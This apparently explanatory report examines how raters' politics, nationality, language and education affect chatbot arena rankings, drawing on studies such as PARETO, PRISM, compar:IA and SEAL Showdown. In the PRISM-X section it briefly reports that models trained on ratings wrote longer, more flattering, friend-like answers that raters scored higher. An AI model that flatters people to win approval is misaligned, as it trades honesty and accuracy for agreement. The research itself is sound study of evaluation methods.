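Conservatives and liberals rank the five chatbots' ordinary answers differently. Conservatives put Claude first and Llama last, while liberals put GPT first and Grok last. GPT ties for third among conservatives, and Llama ties for second among liberals.

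Grok's averages among liberals and conservatives were nearly equal, but the two groups differed more on particular issues. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other four chatbots leaned liberal on average, though not on every issue. On school vouchers, for example, most of the chatbots got more approval from conservatives.

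### Could the order be due to chance?

Only some of the changes in order are too large to be chance. Participants rated 29,736 answers of eight types, so each average in the table is based on roughly 1,900 ratings. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 0.3, the standard error is about 0.007 for each average and about 0.01 for the difference between two chatbots. A gap of 0.02 is therefore borderline, and a gap of 0.04 is unlikely to be chance.

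On this estimate, the gap of 0.04 is large enough to conclude that conservatives prefer Claude's answers to GPT's. Liberals prefer GPT's by only 0.02, which is less certain. The difference between the two groups is 0.06, or about four standard errors, so it is clearer than either group's ranking. The data therefore show that GPT does relatively better with liberals, but they don't firmly establish that liberals would rank it first.

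Among conservatives, the order of GPT, Grok and Llama could easily be due to chance. Grok's last place among liberals is less likely to be, because Grok is 0.08 behind the next chatbot.

The choice of prompts also adds some uncertainty. Ten prompts cannot cover everything people ask about abortion or immigration, and raters might prefer a different chatbot on another ten. All five chatbots answered the same prompts, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove this problem.

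Stray and colleagues also found that age, sex, ethnicity and employment had little effect on approval once they accounted for the issue, the prompt and the participant's side. This is consistent with the age differences in HUMAINE, because older and younger people were about equally approving on average but could still favour different chatbots.

### One-sided and balanced answers

Approval depends much more on whether an answer takes the rater's side than on which chatbot wrote it. Approval averaged about 0.75 when GPT-5.4 argued for a participant's own position and fell below 0.50 when it argued for the opposite one. The five chatbots' ordinary answers differed in approval by at most 0.11 on either side.

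The balanced answers each gave one short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. Conservatives approved of them more than of any chatbot's ordinary answers, and liberals approved of them about as much as of Claude's, Llama's and Gemini's ordinary answers. Participants on both sides rated a balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than one that fully agreed with them.

Balanced answers did worse on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when the answer included both sides instead of only their own, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on cutting police funding. The researchers attribute these drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

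Stray and colleagues designed the study to test their approval-based definition of political neutrality. They first discard any answer if another pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. A small gap alone is not enough because both sides may prefer a different answer. Grok's scores of 0.60 and 0.61 are almost equal, for example, but both sides prefer the balanced answer. The balanced answer was the most neutral by this definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer was the most neutral on more than three.

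Both sides might approve of a false answer. The researchers expect people to object to misleading arguments from their opponents, which would push answers towards accuracy. They have not tested this, and it would not correct a mistake that both sides share.

Hall's raters gave the highest marks to unslanted answers, while PARETO participants gave them to answers arguing their own side. This may be because Hall's categories came from raters' judgements of slant, while Stray and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which side to take. People can easily overlook a slant they agree with. In PARETO, they rated answers that argued only their own side as at least as fair as the balanced ones.

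Another explanation, from Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, is that people may want neutral answers when they stop to think but enjoy agreement in the moment. An arena vote is probably closer to a reaction in the moment, because nobody asks the voter whether an answer was fair to the other side.

### Would the same thing happen on an arena?

Politics may affect which chatbot people use more than it affects blind votes. Hall cites research in which users preferred personalised chatbots that shared their political views, even though those chatbots left them less informed. A chatbot's reputation can matter too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their own misconceptions about economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was 28% less persuasive to people who were told it was biased against their party than to people who were given a neutral message.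 An arena hides the chatbots' names, so someone who would never use Grok because of Elon Musk could still vote for it.

People who haven't been warned about a chatbot's politics don't always notice them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) used chatbots designed to lean left or right and measured how far from their own views participants thought each one was. Chatbots that shared a participant's leaning tended to seem closer, but the difference was only moderate. Arena voters who don't notice a slant in the two answers they compare will have less reason to divide along political lines.

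Arena voters also write their own prompts, while the PARETO participants judged answers to prompts written by other people. Hall points out that models tend to adjust their answers to the beliefs users express. If a conservative asks an angry question about immigration, both chatbots may give conservative-leaning answers, and a liberal who asks about the same subject might also get two congenial answers. The voter would then have less political difference to judge.

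The length of an answer also matters. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT presented left-leaning arguments more often than other chatbots did. The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second point of view. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test without the limit, and 62% of the answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Removing the other instructions, such as writing at a ninth-grade level, reduced this to 34%. The PARETO answers were limited to about 150 words, so chatbots that can write at any length on an arena might seem more balanced.

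None of these studies used arena votes, and the public vote data doesn't include voters' politics. We can therefore only estimate the effect on a ranking, using the share of prompts that are political and how much raters with different politics disagree about them.

### How many prompts are political?

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found at least one political message in 3.9% of 991,075 conversations from Chatbot Arena and a demonstration site for the Vicuna model. These conversations took place from April to August 2023 and form one of three public collections, totaling 4.3 million conversations, that Zu classified using language models.

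Zu's broad definition of politics includes questions about courts, taxes and government services, and even help with an official form. The classifier was also more likely to include a borderline message than to miss a political one. Users expressed an opinion in only 10.6% of the political conversations, which is about one in 240 of all conversations. Across the three collections, nearly two-thirds of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument.

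Other collections suggest that 4% is a reasonable figure for ordinary use. Zu found politics in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, a collection from free public versions of ChatGPT. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 3.5% for 42,300 WildChat conversations from the US, using a narrower definition that excluded passing mentions. The share was 18.7% among conversations that people chose to share through public links, probably because people are more likely to share conversations about politics than about routine tasks.

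The share on Arena may have changed since 2023, particularly as coding has grown. Elections can also change what people write. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political conversations from US users in WildChat contained more opinions, stronger emotions and more extreme positions. Similar conversations from other countries did not change this way, and the result did not substantially increase how often US users brought up politics.

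### The effect on a general ranking

Suppose that 5% of an arena's prompts are political. On those prompts, chatbot A's win rate against chatbot B is 20 percentage points higher among liberals than among conservatives. Liberals also cast 80% of the votes but make up only 50% of the target population, a difference of 30 points. If both sides vote the same way on everything else, the error in A's overall win rate is the voter-mix error derived earlier, multiplied by the share of prompts that are political:

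5% × 20% × 30% = 0.3 percentage points

For two evenly matched chatbots, this is about 2 arena points. It would not have reversed Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026, but it could swap the ranks of two chatbots that are almost tied.

All three inputs are illustrative. The measured share of political prompts is 3.9%, and PARETO provides a rough check on the 20-point difference. If a person's ratings of two answers vary independently around the averages, by the same 0.3 as before, the approval scores imply that GPT would win about 46% of comparisons with Claude among conservatives and 52% among liberals, a difference of about 6 points. The table uses differences estimated in this way, the measured share of political prompts, and the same 30-point error in the mix of voters.

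| Pair of answers | Difference between the sides' win rates | Shift in a general ranking | Shift in a ranking of political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 6 percentage points | 0.5 arena points | 13 arena points |
| GPT and Grok | 10 percentage points | 0.8 arena points | 21 arena points |
| Answers arguing opposite sides | 48 percentage points | 4 arena points | 103 arena points |

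GPT and Grok have the largest difference of any two chatbots in PARETO, so the original assumption of 20 points looks high for chatbots giving their ordinary answers, though it would be low for two chatbots that openly took opposite sides.

The conversion could understate the differences, because a generous rater gives high marks to both answers, and comparing them side by side removes that variation. On the other hand, the researchers chose especially divisive issues, while many political prompts on an arena are only about how something works.

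The political makeup of Arena's voters is the least certain input. A 30-point error would be large, and the actual error could be much smaller or in the opposite political direction. With a 15-point error, every shift in the general ranking would be half as large.

The calculation also assumes that conservatives and liberals agree about answers to non-political prompts, which make up the other 95%. The small political differences in HUMAINE make a gap of 2 percentage points on these prompts plausible. With even that gap, the same error in the voter mix would add about 4 arena points. Differences in taste over recipes, emails and code could therefore affect a general ranking more than disagreement about abortion, because prompts about them are so much more common.

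A ranking based only on political prompts would be far more sensitive to the mix of voters, because no other prompts would dilute the disagreement. In the original example, the error would rise from 0.3 to 6 percentage points, or about 42 arena points. This is more than the 26 points between first and tenth place on the November 2026 leaderboard.

Arena probably has enough votes to produce such a ranking. If 3.9% of the 9.2 million votes on that leaderboard concerned politics, that would be about 360,000 votes, an average of nearly 1,700 battles per chatbot. The confidence intervals could then be fairly narrow even if the order depended on whether more conservatives or more liberals had voted.

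## Do country, language and culture change which answers people prefer?

Chatbot rankings differ between countries and languages, but culture is only one possible reason. A chatbot may write better English than Hindi, people in different places ask about different things, and many national samples are so small that chance could change the rankings. People in the same country also disagree widely about which values they want in an answer, so nationality is probably a poor guide to how someone would vote in a single comparison.

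### Raters from 75 countries

The broadest evidence comes from PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. After an opening survey, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in November and December 2023. PRISM's rankings can still show whether people from different places disagree, though they are no use for choosing a chatbot today because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

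The researchers recruited 300 people in the US and 300 in the UK, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited the rest of the sample through 33 smaller national studies, with quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of people. All participants spoke English and did paid tasks on Prolific. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 65% of the participants were white and over 40% came from the US and UK.

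The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the participant or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community, culture or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't try to match their earlier scores. The participant then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

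To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues treated every pair of answers to the same opening message as a battle. The answer with the higher rating won, and close ratings counted as a tie. They then used a method inspired by PageRank, the formula Google developed to rank web pages. In this method, an imaginary person keeps moving from model to model and is more likely to move to one that wins more battles. The models where this person spends the most time rank highest.

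### How far the rankings moved between regions

Google's Palm 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall. Meta's Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, ranked seven places higher in Africa. Everyone wrote in English, so these shifts can't be due to a model writing one language better than another.

These differences in preference could be due to the questions people asked. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of the three types of conversation. But an American and a Kenyan who each discussed two controversies could still have chosen very different ones.

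Chance is a bigger problem, since even random samples of 100 participants gave unstable rankings. A sample of that size produces about 2,800 battles, or 14 per pair of models. Each model appears in about 270 battles, so its win rate has a standard error of around 3 percentage points, which equals about 21 arena points. The true uncertainty is larger because each person rated several answers.

The regional groups can't have been much bigger than this, because only about 900 people remained for the rest of the world after the American and British samples were removed. Each of the 21 models also had a rank in at least five regions, which gives more than a hundred shifts in rank to choose from. The largest of these would look impressive by chance even if every region had the same tastes.

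The shifts are therefore weak evidence that Africans liked Mistral 7B more than other people did. Most regions also included participants from only a few countries, so the African group does not represent the whole continent. Researchers could test the result with PRISM's public data by comparing each region's ranking with the rankings of random groups of participants of the same size.

### Why GPT models did worse than on Chatbot Arena

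PRISM's ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's. Kirk and colleagues compared the 14 models that appeared in both. They drew 80 battles for each pair of models from each dataset and repeated this 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while some smaller models that anyone can download, such as Zephyr-7B, did significantly better.

PRISM's more international raters might explain this, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. Arena's visitors asked for more help with code and practical tasks, while PRISM steered four of every six conversations towards values or controversy. A model that avoids controversial subjects would do worse in PRISM than in Arena even if the same people voted in both.

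The ratings give this explanation some support. After reading battles between GPT-4 models and Command, a model from the company Cohere, the researchers suspected that refusals and formatting mattered. They tested this on about 30,000 answers:

| Feature of the answer | Associated change in rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Refusal to engage | −9.0 |
| Phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" | −2.3 |
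| Numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Line breaks | −10.8 |
| 100 extra characters | +2.7 |

These features and two others together explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings, leaving most of it unexplained. Kirk and colleagues also report that when at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73% of the time. This is weaker evidence that people dislike refusals than it sounds, because if one of four models refuses, someone choosing at random will pick one of the other three 75% of the time.

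The 50-word limit may also have mattered. Arena visitors can reward long, detailed explanations, which PRISM's participants never saw. If the GPT models' advantage came partly from long answers, the limit would have removed that part.

The raters' incentives also differed, since PRISM paid people £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, while Arena's visitors brought their own questions. With so many differences, the comparison doesn't show that a more international group of raters would have ranked GPT models lower on Arena. Asking PRISM's participants to judge battles from Arena would be a much better test.

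### When one group chooses for another

Rankings often lead people to use a chatbot that others chose. Kirk and colleagues imitated this in an experiment where panels of Americans picked a model. All-white panels chose less well for non-white participants. The researchers also tried mixed panels of 10, 20 and 50 people, and panels of 100 men or 100 people aged 45 and over.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Panels drawn from one group also tended to leave people outside that group worse off. All-male panels, for example, made worse choices for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. Results were similar in the British sample. In the US sample, no model was the first choice of a majority.

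If the same pattern holds between countries, a chatbot that Americans choose will suit people in other countries less well. But the experiment compared groups within the US and within the UK, so it doesn't test this directly. Kirk and colleagues also warn that a panel's choice may reflect the topics its members discussed rather than their tastes.

### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, in September 2025. The share who used a chatbot every day had risen from 5% in 2023 to 32%, but participants' stated preferences had changed much less. When shown the instructions they had written for an ideal AI two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted.

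The participants then compared four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the standard model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and the third on the same ratings while also adapting it to each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant, based either on demographic details or on a summary of their earlier answers and conversations.

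| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Average rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings and adapted to the participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings, and adapting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. This suggests that people from many countries reward some of the same qualities, though these may not be good ones. The trained models wrote longer, more flattering answers that sounded more like a friend's, and participants tended to rate answers with these qualities higher.

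The model was less popular when it was given a description of the participant, but this doesn't show that backgrounds are irrelevant. Its answers were shorter than the standard version's, which accounted for much of the difference. The model may also have predicted poorly what a person of a certain age and job would want.

### Disagreement within countries

Zhang and colleagues studied values more directly in the project that produced the Community Alignment dataset. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants so that each country's sample matched its population by age, gender, education and region.

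The researchers focused on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. For each prompt, participants chose among two answers near opposite ends of a scale, a balanced answer and an ordinary answer from Llama. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a user is struggling with a loss. One answer expresses hope that the user's faith will bring them strength, while another includes a reminder that healing takes time.

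In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. Some Indians leaned towards secular values and self-expression, for example, and some French people towards traditional values and security. A single "French" or "Indian" ranking would therefore combine quite different preferences.

Countries can still differ in their values overall. Agarwal and colleagues took the survey responses of 500 people, 100 each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and trained a simple classifier to guess each person's country. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

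People within each country could still disagree widely, because the classifier could combine many small differences between countries. Suppose 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% in another do. One answer would let you guess a person's country correctly only 60% of the time, but answers to 50 independent questions like this would raise that to about 92%. An arena vote is more like one question than fifty, so cultural differences could be real and important without helping much to predict how someone will vote.

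### Why chatbots may hide cultural differences

People can vote for an answer that reflects their values only if one of the chatbots offers it. Zhang and colleagues found that when 21 models answered the survey's prompts in English, the answers reflected the values of only 41% of the participants. When the researchers drew four ordinary answers at a time from the same model, the sets included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a security-minded one 30% of the time.

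The models could write such answers but usually didn't. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then tested whether PRISM's answers were varied enough to reveal a preference for particular values. An AI judge chose the answer it considered closer to a given value, such as tradition. Models trained on these choices barely changed. When they replaced PRISM's answers with more diverse ones, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

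The judge agreed with hand-made labels in 86% of test comparisons about tradition. The same judge labelled both sets of answers, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference. Real people weigh values against many other things, so they would probably have had even fewer chances to show a preference for tradition. PRISM may therefore understate how much cultures would disagree if chatbots differed more in their values. But the small differences are the relevant ones for an arena that compares today's chatbots.

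The Community Alignment dataset, which is separate from the survey, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose between the same answers, so researchers can compare their choices. But the dataset covers only two countries outside Europe and North America. Agarwal and colleagues also object that ratings of general-purpose answers mix people's values with everything else they care about.

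Agarwal and colleagues instead used survey responses to generate artificial preferences for people in 20 countries, then trained models on those preferences. They asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values, and participants favoured the newly trained models' answers. The researchers had chosen the prompts on which the models differed most, so the result shows that people can recognise their country's values when the contrast is large. It doesn't show that they would vote for answers expressing those values, since a secular Brazilian may recognise a traditional answer as typical of Brazil and still dislike it.

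### Skill in a language or taste?

Arena publishes separate rankings for different languages, which can differ considerably. Khalaf and colleagues measured how often two randomly drawn language groups would disagree about which of two chatbots was better. Larger groups were more likely to be drawn. For the five most disputed pairs of chatbots, the groups would disagree 42% to 47% of the time. The disagreement was usually between votes on English prompts and votes on prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian.

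Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash overall, but people writing in other languages liked Gemini much better than English speakers did. This pair is among the most extreme of many, so chance probably exaggerates the difference between the language groups.

Gemini might simply write better Polish, so this result doesn't show that Polish and American tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues also found that the values in chatbots' answers change with the language. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned less strongly towards secular values and self-expression than English ones, and some models' answers in Hindi moved towards tradition and security. Voters in two languages are therefore judging different answers, even when the chatbots and questions are the same.

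| Evidence | What raters read | What could explain a difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | English answers to their own prompts | Questions or taste |
| Community Alignment survey | Translations of the same answers | Taste or translation |
| Arena's language rankings | Answers in the language of their own prompts | Questions, taste or the chatbot's skill in the language |

Bilingual raters could help separate these explanations. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of battles among Americans writing in English and 45% among Indians writing in Hindi. If the same Indians choose A 58% of the time when they write in English, then 13 of the 15 points come from changing the language and only 2 from changing the raters. Some of the 13 points could still come from people asking different things in each language, but giving everyone translations of the same prompts would remove that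 difference.

The distinction between fluency and taste matters more to a developer than to someone who just wants a good chatbot for writing in Polish. The developer can fix poor Polish with better training but can't make voters with opposite values agree. For the user, fluency and taste both affect how useful the chatbot will be.

### Indian languages

Ratings that score language and content separately can also help. In 2024, Watts, Gumma and colleagues collected 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages for *PARIKSHA*. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B consistently did best, ahead of models that developers had adapted for Indian languages. In Hindi, raters gave separate marks for acceptable language, for how well the answer did the task and for avoiding made-up content:

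| Model | Language (out of 2) | Task (out of 2) | No made-up content (out of 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.95 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 4.85 |
| AryaBhatta-Llama3GenZ | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 4.70 |
| AryaBhatta-GemmaGenZ | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 4.20 |
| SamwaadLLM | 1.75 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 4.15 |

AryaBhatta-GemmaGenZ, one of the adapted models, got full marks for its Hindi but did not place near the top, because it was worse at the tasks and made more things up. The marks are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests only about 20 prompts per model, so the order of the top three could be chance. GemmaGenZ's lower marks for the tasks are harder to explain by chance. These models are more than two years old, and the gap may have changed.

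Khan (2025), in *Indic LLM-Arena*, describes an arena site for India launched by AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Like Arena, the site uses anonymous battles and the Bradley-Terry model. Visitors can type or speak, and they can mix languages in one sentence, as many Indians do with Hindi and English. The site launched in November 2025 without a ranking because AI4Bharat wanted to collect enough votes first.

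One of Khan's examples shows how hard it is to separate skill from culture. Someone in India asks a chatbot to suggest a housewarming gift, and it recommends a bottle of wine. Khan says sweets or an idol of the god Ganesha would be more suitable. A vote against the wine looks like a cultural preference, but the chatbot also failed to recognise what would be appropriate. An American who knew the customs might well vote the same way.

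### France's arena and the success of Mistral

France's state-run arena, *compar:IA*, has enough votes for a detailed comparison with Arena. About 89% of its prompts are in French, and it has published a Bradley-Terry ranking since November 2025. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 non-tied votes on its French conversations.

The 49 chatbots on both compar:IA and Arena ranked in a broadly similar order. The correlation between their ranks on the two sites was 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.

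If the chatbots' skill in French caused most of the remaining difference, compar:IA should agree better with Arena's ranking for French prompts. The correlation with that ranking was 0.78, which gives no sign of better agreement. But the comparison covers only 40 chatbots, and Arena's French ranking is probably less precise because it uses fewer votes. French made up less than 2% of the early conversations that Chiang and colleagues collected.

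French voters seemed to like chatbots from the French company Mistral, which held three of the top nine places in the ranking that Zilinskas and colleagues calculated. The votes are blind, so national loyalty should have little influence, although visitors had picked the two competitors themselves in 19% of the battles. Mistral's chatbots might also write more natural French or give answers that suit French culture better.

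Formatting is another possible explanation. Mistral's chatbots use a lot of bold text, headings and lists, and answers with these features tended to win. When the researchers adjusted for formatting, all three chatbots fell sharply.

| Chatbot | Original rank | Rank after adjusting for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 15 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 |
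| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |

The shifts were even larger on compar:IA's own website in July 2026. The site's adjustment, which covers length as well as formatting, moved Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th and GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st. A chatbot's apparent popularity with French voters can therefore depend heavily on the length and formatting of its answers.

Clear headings can make an answer better, so this doesn't prove that formatting fooled the voters. The preference for well-formatted answers also doesn't seem particular to French voters, since Arena makes a similar adjustment for its own voters. Adjusting compar:IA's ranking for formatting brought it slightly closer to every Arena ranking that Zilinskas and colleagues tried, but the changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

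How the two sites run the models could also affect the rankings. For a time, compar:IA gave no background instructions to models that anyone can download, while proprietary models usually came with some. Some outside services running the models may also use compressed versions, which can give worse answers. A chatbot could therefore rank lower in France than on Arena because the French site ran a weaker version of it.

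Finally, compar:IA's voters are not representative of the French population. Schools and universities use the site widely, and its team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through an online course in digital skills. Science and education together account for 32% of the topics. The site doesn't record voters' age or education, so an apparent French preference could partly be a student preference.

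## Do education and expertise change the judgement?

Raters who check the facts catch mistakes that others miss, but there is very little evidence on whether education by itself changes which chatbot people prefer. Education, knowledge of the subject and time spent checking are easy to confuse. A plumber who left school at 16 might spot a mistake in advice about a broken boiler that a historian with a doctorate may miss, and both can miss a wrong date if they don't look it up.

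### Direct evidence on education

Scale AI knows how much education the voters on its arena, Showdown, have had, because it takes this information from their résumés. The voters are people in Scale's network of contributors, who get free access to chatbots and occasionally see a request to compare two answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) divides them as follows:

| Education | Share of users |
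|---|---|
| Doctoral or research programme, completed or under way | 21.3% |
| Finished college and working in a professional field | 35.3% |
| Enrolled in college | 32.0% |
| High school or less | 5.1% |
| Other | 6.4% |

Scale AI adds the first two rows and says that more than half of its users hold an advanced or professional degree. That figure is probably too high, because the second row includes people who have a job and only a bachelor's degree. The voters are still highly educated, and those who never went to college cast too few votes to produce a precise ranking of their own.

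In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) promised rankings by education level when the arena launched, but the early results listed there are by region, language and age group. The technical report gives no ranking by education either.

Panel studies add little evidence about education. PRISM's public data include participants' education, so other researchers could calculate a ranking of chatbots for each level. But Kirk and colleagues left education out when they tested whether participants' backgrounds predicted the topics they asked about. Stray and colleagues found that some attributes had little effect on approval in PARETO, the study of political answers, but that finding does not cover education.

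Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, which is the closest thing to a null result. Education alone can't explain more than that, but as with age, graduates and non-graduates could still differ modestly in how they rank chatbots.

### Software engineers and everyone else

A person's job is a better guide to what they know than their years of schooling. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, sorted Showdown's voters into 12 professions using the latest job title on their résumés. They found that a Bradley-Terry model predicted votes better when it included profession, even after they accounted for the topic of the prompt.

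They report that the effect was statistically significant but not how large it was. The test statistic allows a rough estimate. If profession made no difference, the statistic would average about 209, the number of terms the researchers added to the model. It was 393, or 305 after they allowed for topic. If the test used all of the roughly 108,000 battles in the data, this excess means that a profession's win rates typically differ from the overall ones by about 2 percentage points (about 14 arena points), or 1.5 (about 10 arena points) after allowing for topic. The true effect may be smaller, because this kind of test treats repeated votes by one person as independent.

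Some chatbots moved much more than this. In 32,535 battles about code, software engineers ranked Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models clearly higher than other voters did. The engineers may have noticed strengths in the code that other people couldn't see, but they also asked different questions. Technology professionals wrote 30% of all technology prompts, but half of those about running large-scale software infrastructure and only 19% of those about building AI models. If Claude is particularly good at infrastructure, the difference in prompts alone could explain its higher rank.

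Scale also has a commercial reason to emphasise these differences, since it sells AI developers access to experts.

### What happened when experts checked the votes

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley, who had more time than Arena's voters, judge the same answers. The researchers randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, though it is unclear whether this means 160 per opponent or 160 in total. The students did not know which model had written each answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

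| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters agreed with expert 1 | Voters agreed with expert 2 | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues say that the experts disagreed with each other mainly because some prompts have no single right answer. They attribute most of the remaining gap between voters and experts to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. This is plausible, but they don't report how many disagreements involved a factual error.

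Almost all of the gap comes from the battles with Llama. In the battles with GPT-3.5, voters agreed with the second expert slightly more often than the first expert did. Each agreement rate has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, so chance could explain that reversal, but hardly the whole gap in the Llama battles.

The "experts" were highly educated, but nothing suggests that they specialised in the subjects of the prompts, and some of the voters may have been graduate students too. The clearest difference between the groups is that the experts had instructions to check the facts, so the study is better evidence about the effect of fact-checking than about the effect of education or specialist knowledge. The voters also had an advantage, because they had written the prompts and knew what they wanted.

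The two experts, who checked the answers, preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than voters did. Voters preferred it to Llama in 81% of battles, and the experts did in 89% and 87%. Against GPT-3.5, the figures were 76% for voters and 83% and 89% for the experts. These differences would add between 66 and 167 arena points to GPT-4-Turbo's lead, depending on the expert and the opponent. The second expert's verdicts also put Llama slightly above GPT-3.5, the reverse of the voters' order, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

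### Why close contests are a harder test

Two people will often agree by chance if one chatbot is much stronger. Suppose each of them independently prefers GPT-4-Turbo in a random 80% of battles. Both choose it 64% of the time and both choose its opponent 4% of the time, so they agree in 68% of battles.

The same calculation with the actual win rates predicts that voters and experts would agree 67% to 75% of the time by chance. They agreed 73% to 83% of the time, though voters and the first expert agreed slightly less often than predicted on the Llama battles. The predictions are approximate because they leave out ties, but they make the agreement much less impressive. The study shows that voters and careful checkers pick the same winner when one model is far ahead. It provides little evidence about chatbots with nearly equal scores, where people would agree only half the time by chance.

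Voters who overlook errors can still put two close chatbots in the right order. If experts prefer chatbot A in 55% of battles and voters get a random tenth of battles wrong, A still wins 54%. The order can change if voters overlook one chatbot's errors more often than the other's. Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 51 of 100 battles against Gemini 4 Argon. If a more careful reading of the answers would turn two of those wins into losses and no losses into wins, Argon would be ahead.

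A few unusual votes can also affect rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two human votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change a ranking at the top. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to assess the two votes, and it labelled both as untypical of what users prefer.

The same researchers examined MT-Bench, the set of 80 questions for which Zheng and colleagues had collected expert votes. The ranking based on those votes was harder to overturn than one based on an AI judge's choices, and the researchers suggest that expertise may be the reason. On Chatbot Arena, neither human nor AI votes were clearly more robust. Expert votes may therefore be more stable than ordinary voters' votes, but in this comparison the two groups didn't judge the same questions.

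### Confident answers hide their mistakes

Raters can miss errors even when asked to look for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid raters to score 900 answers for overall quality and a separate group to mark each answer for ten kinds of error. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

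They then tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many errors people notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of raters, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

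| Tone | Answers that raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported errors in cautious answers a little over half as often as the researchers did, and in assertive answers less than a tenth as often. The assertive answers may have contained more errors than the cautious ones, but the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so this is uncertain. The evidence that raters missed most of the errors is much clearer.

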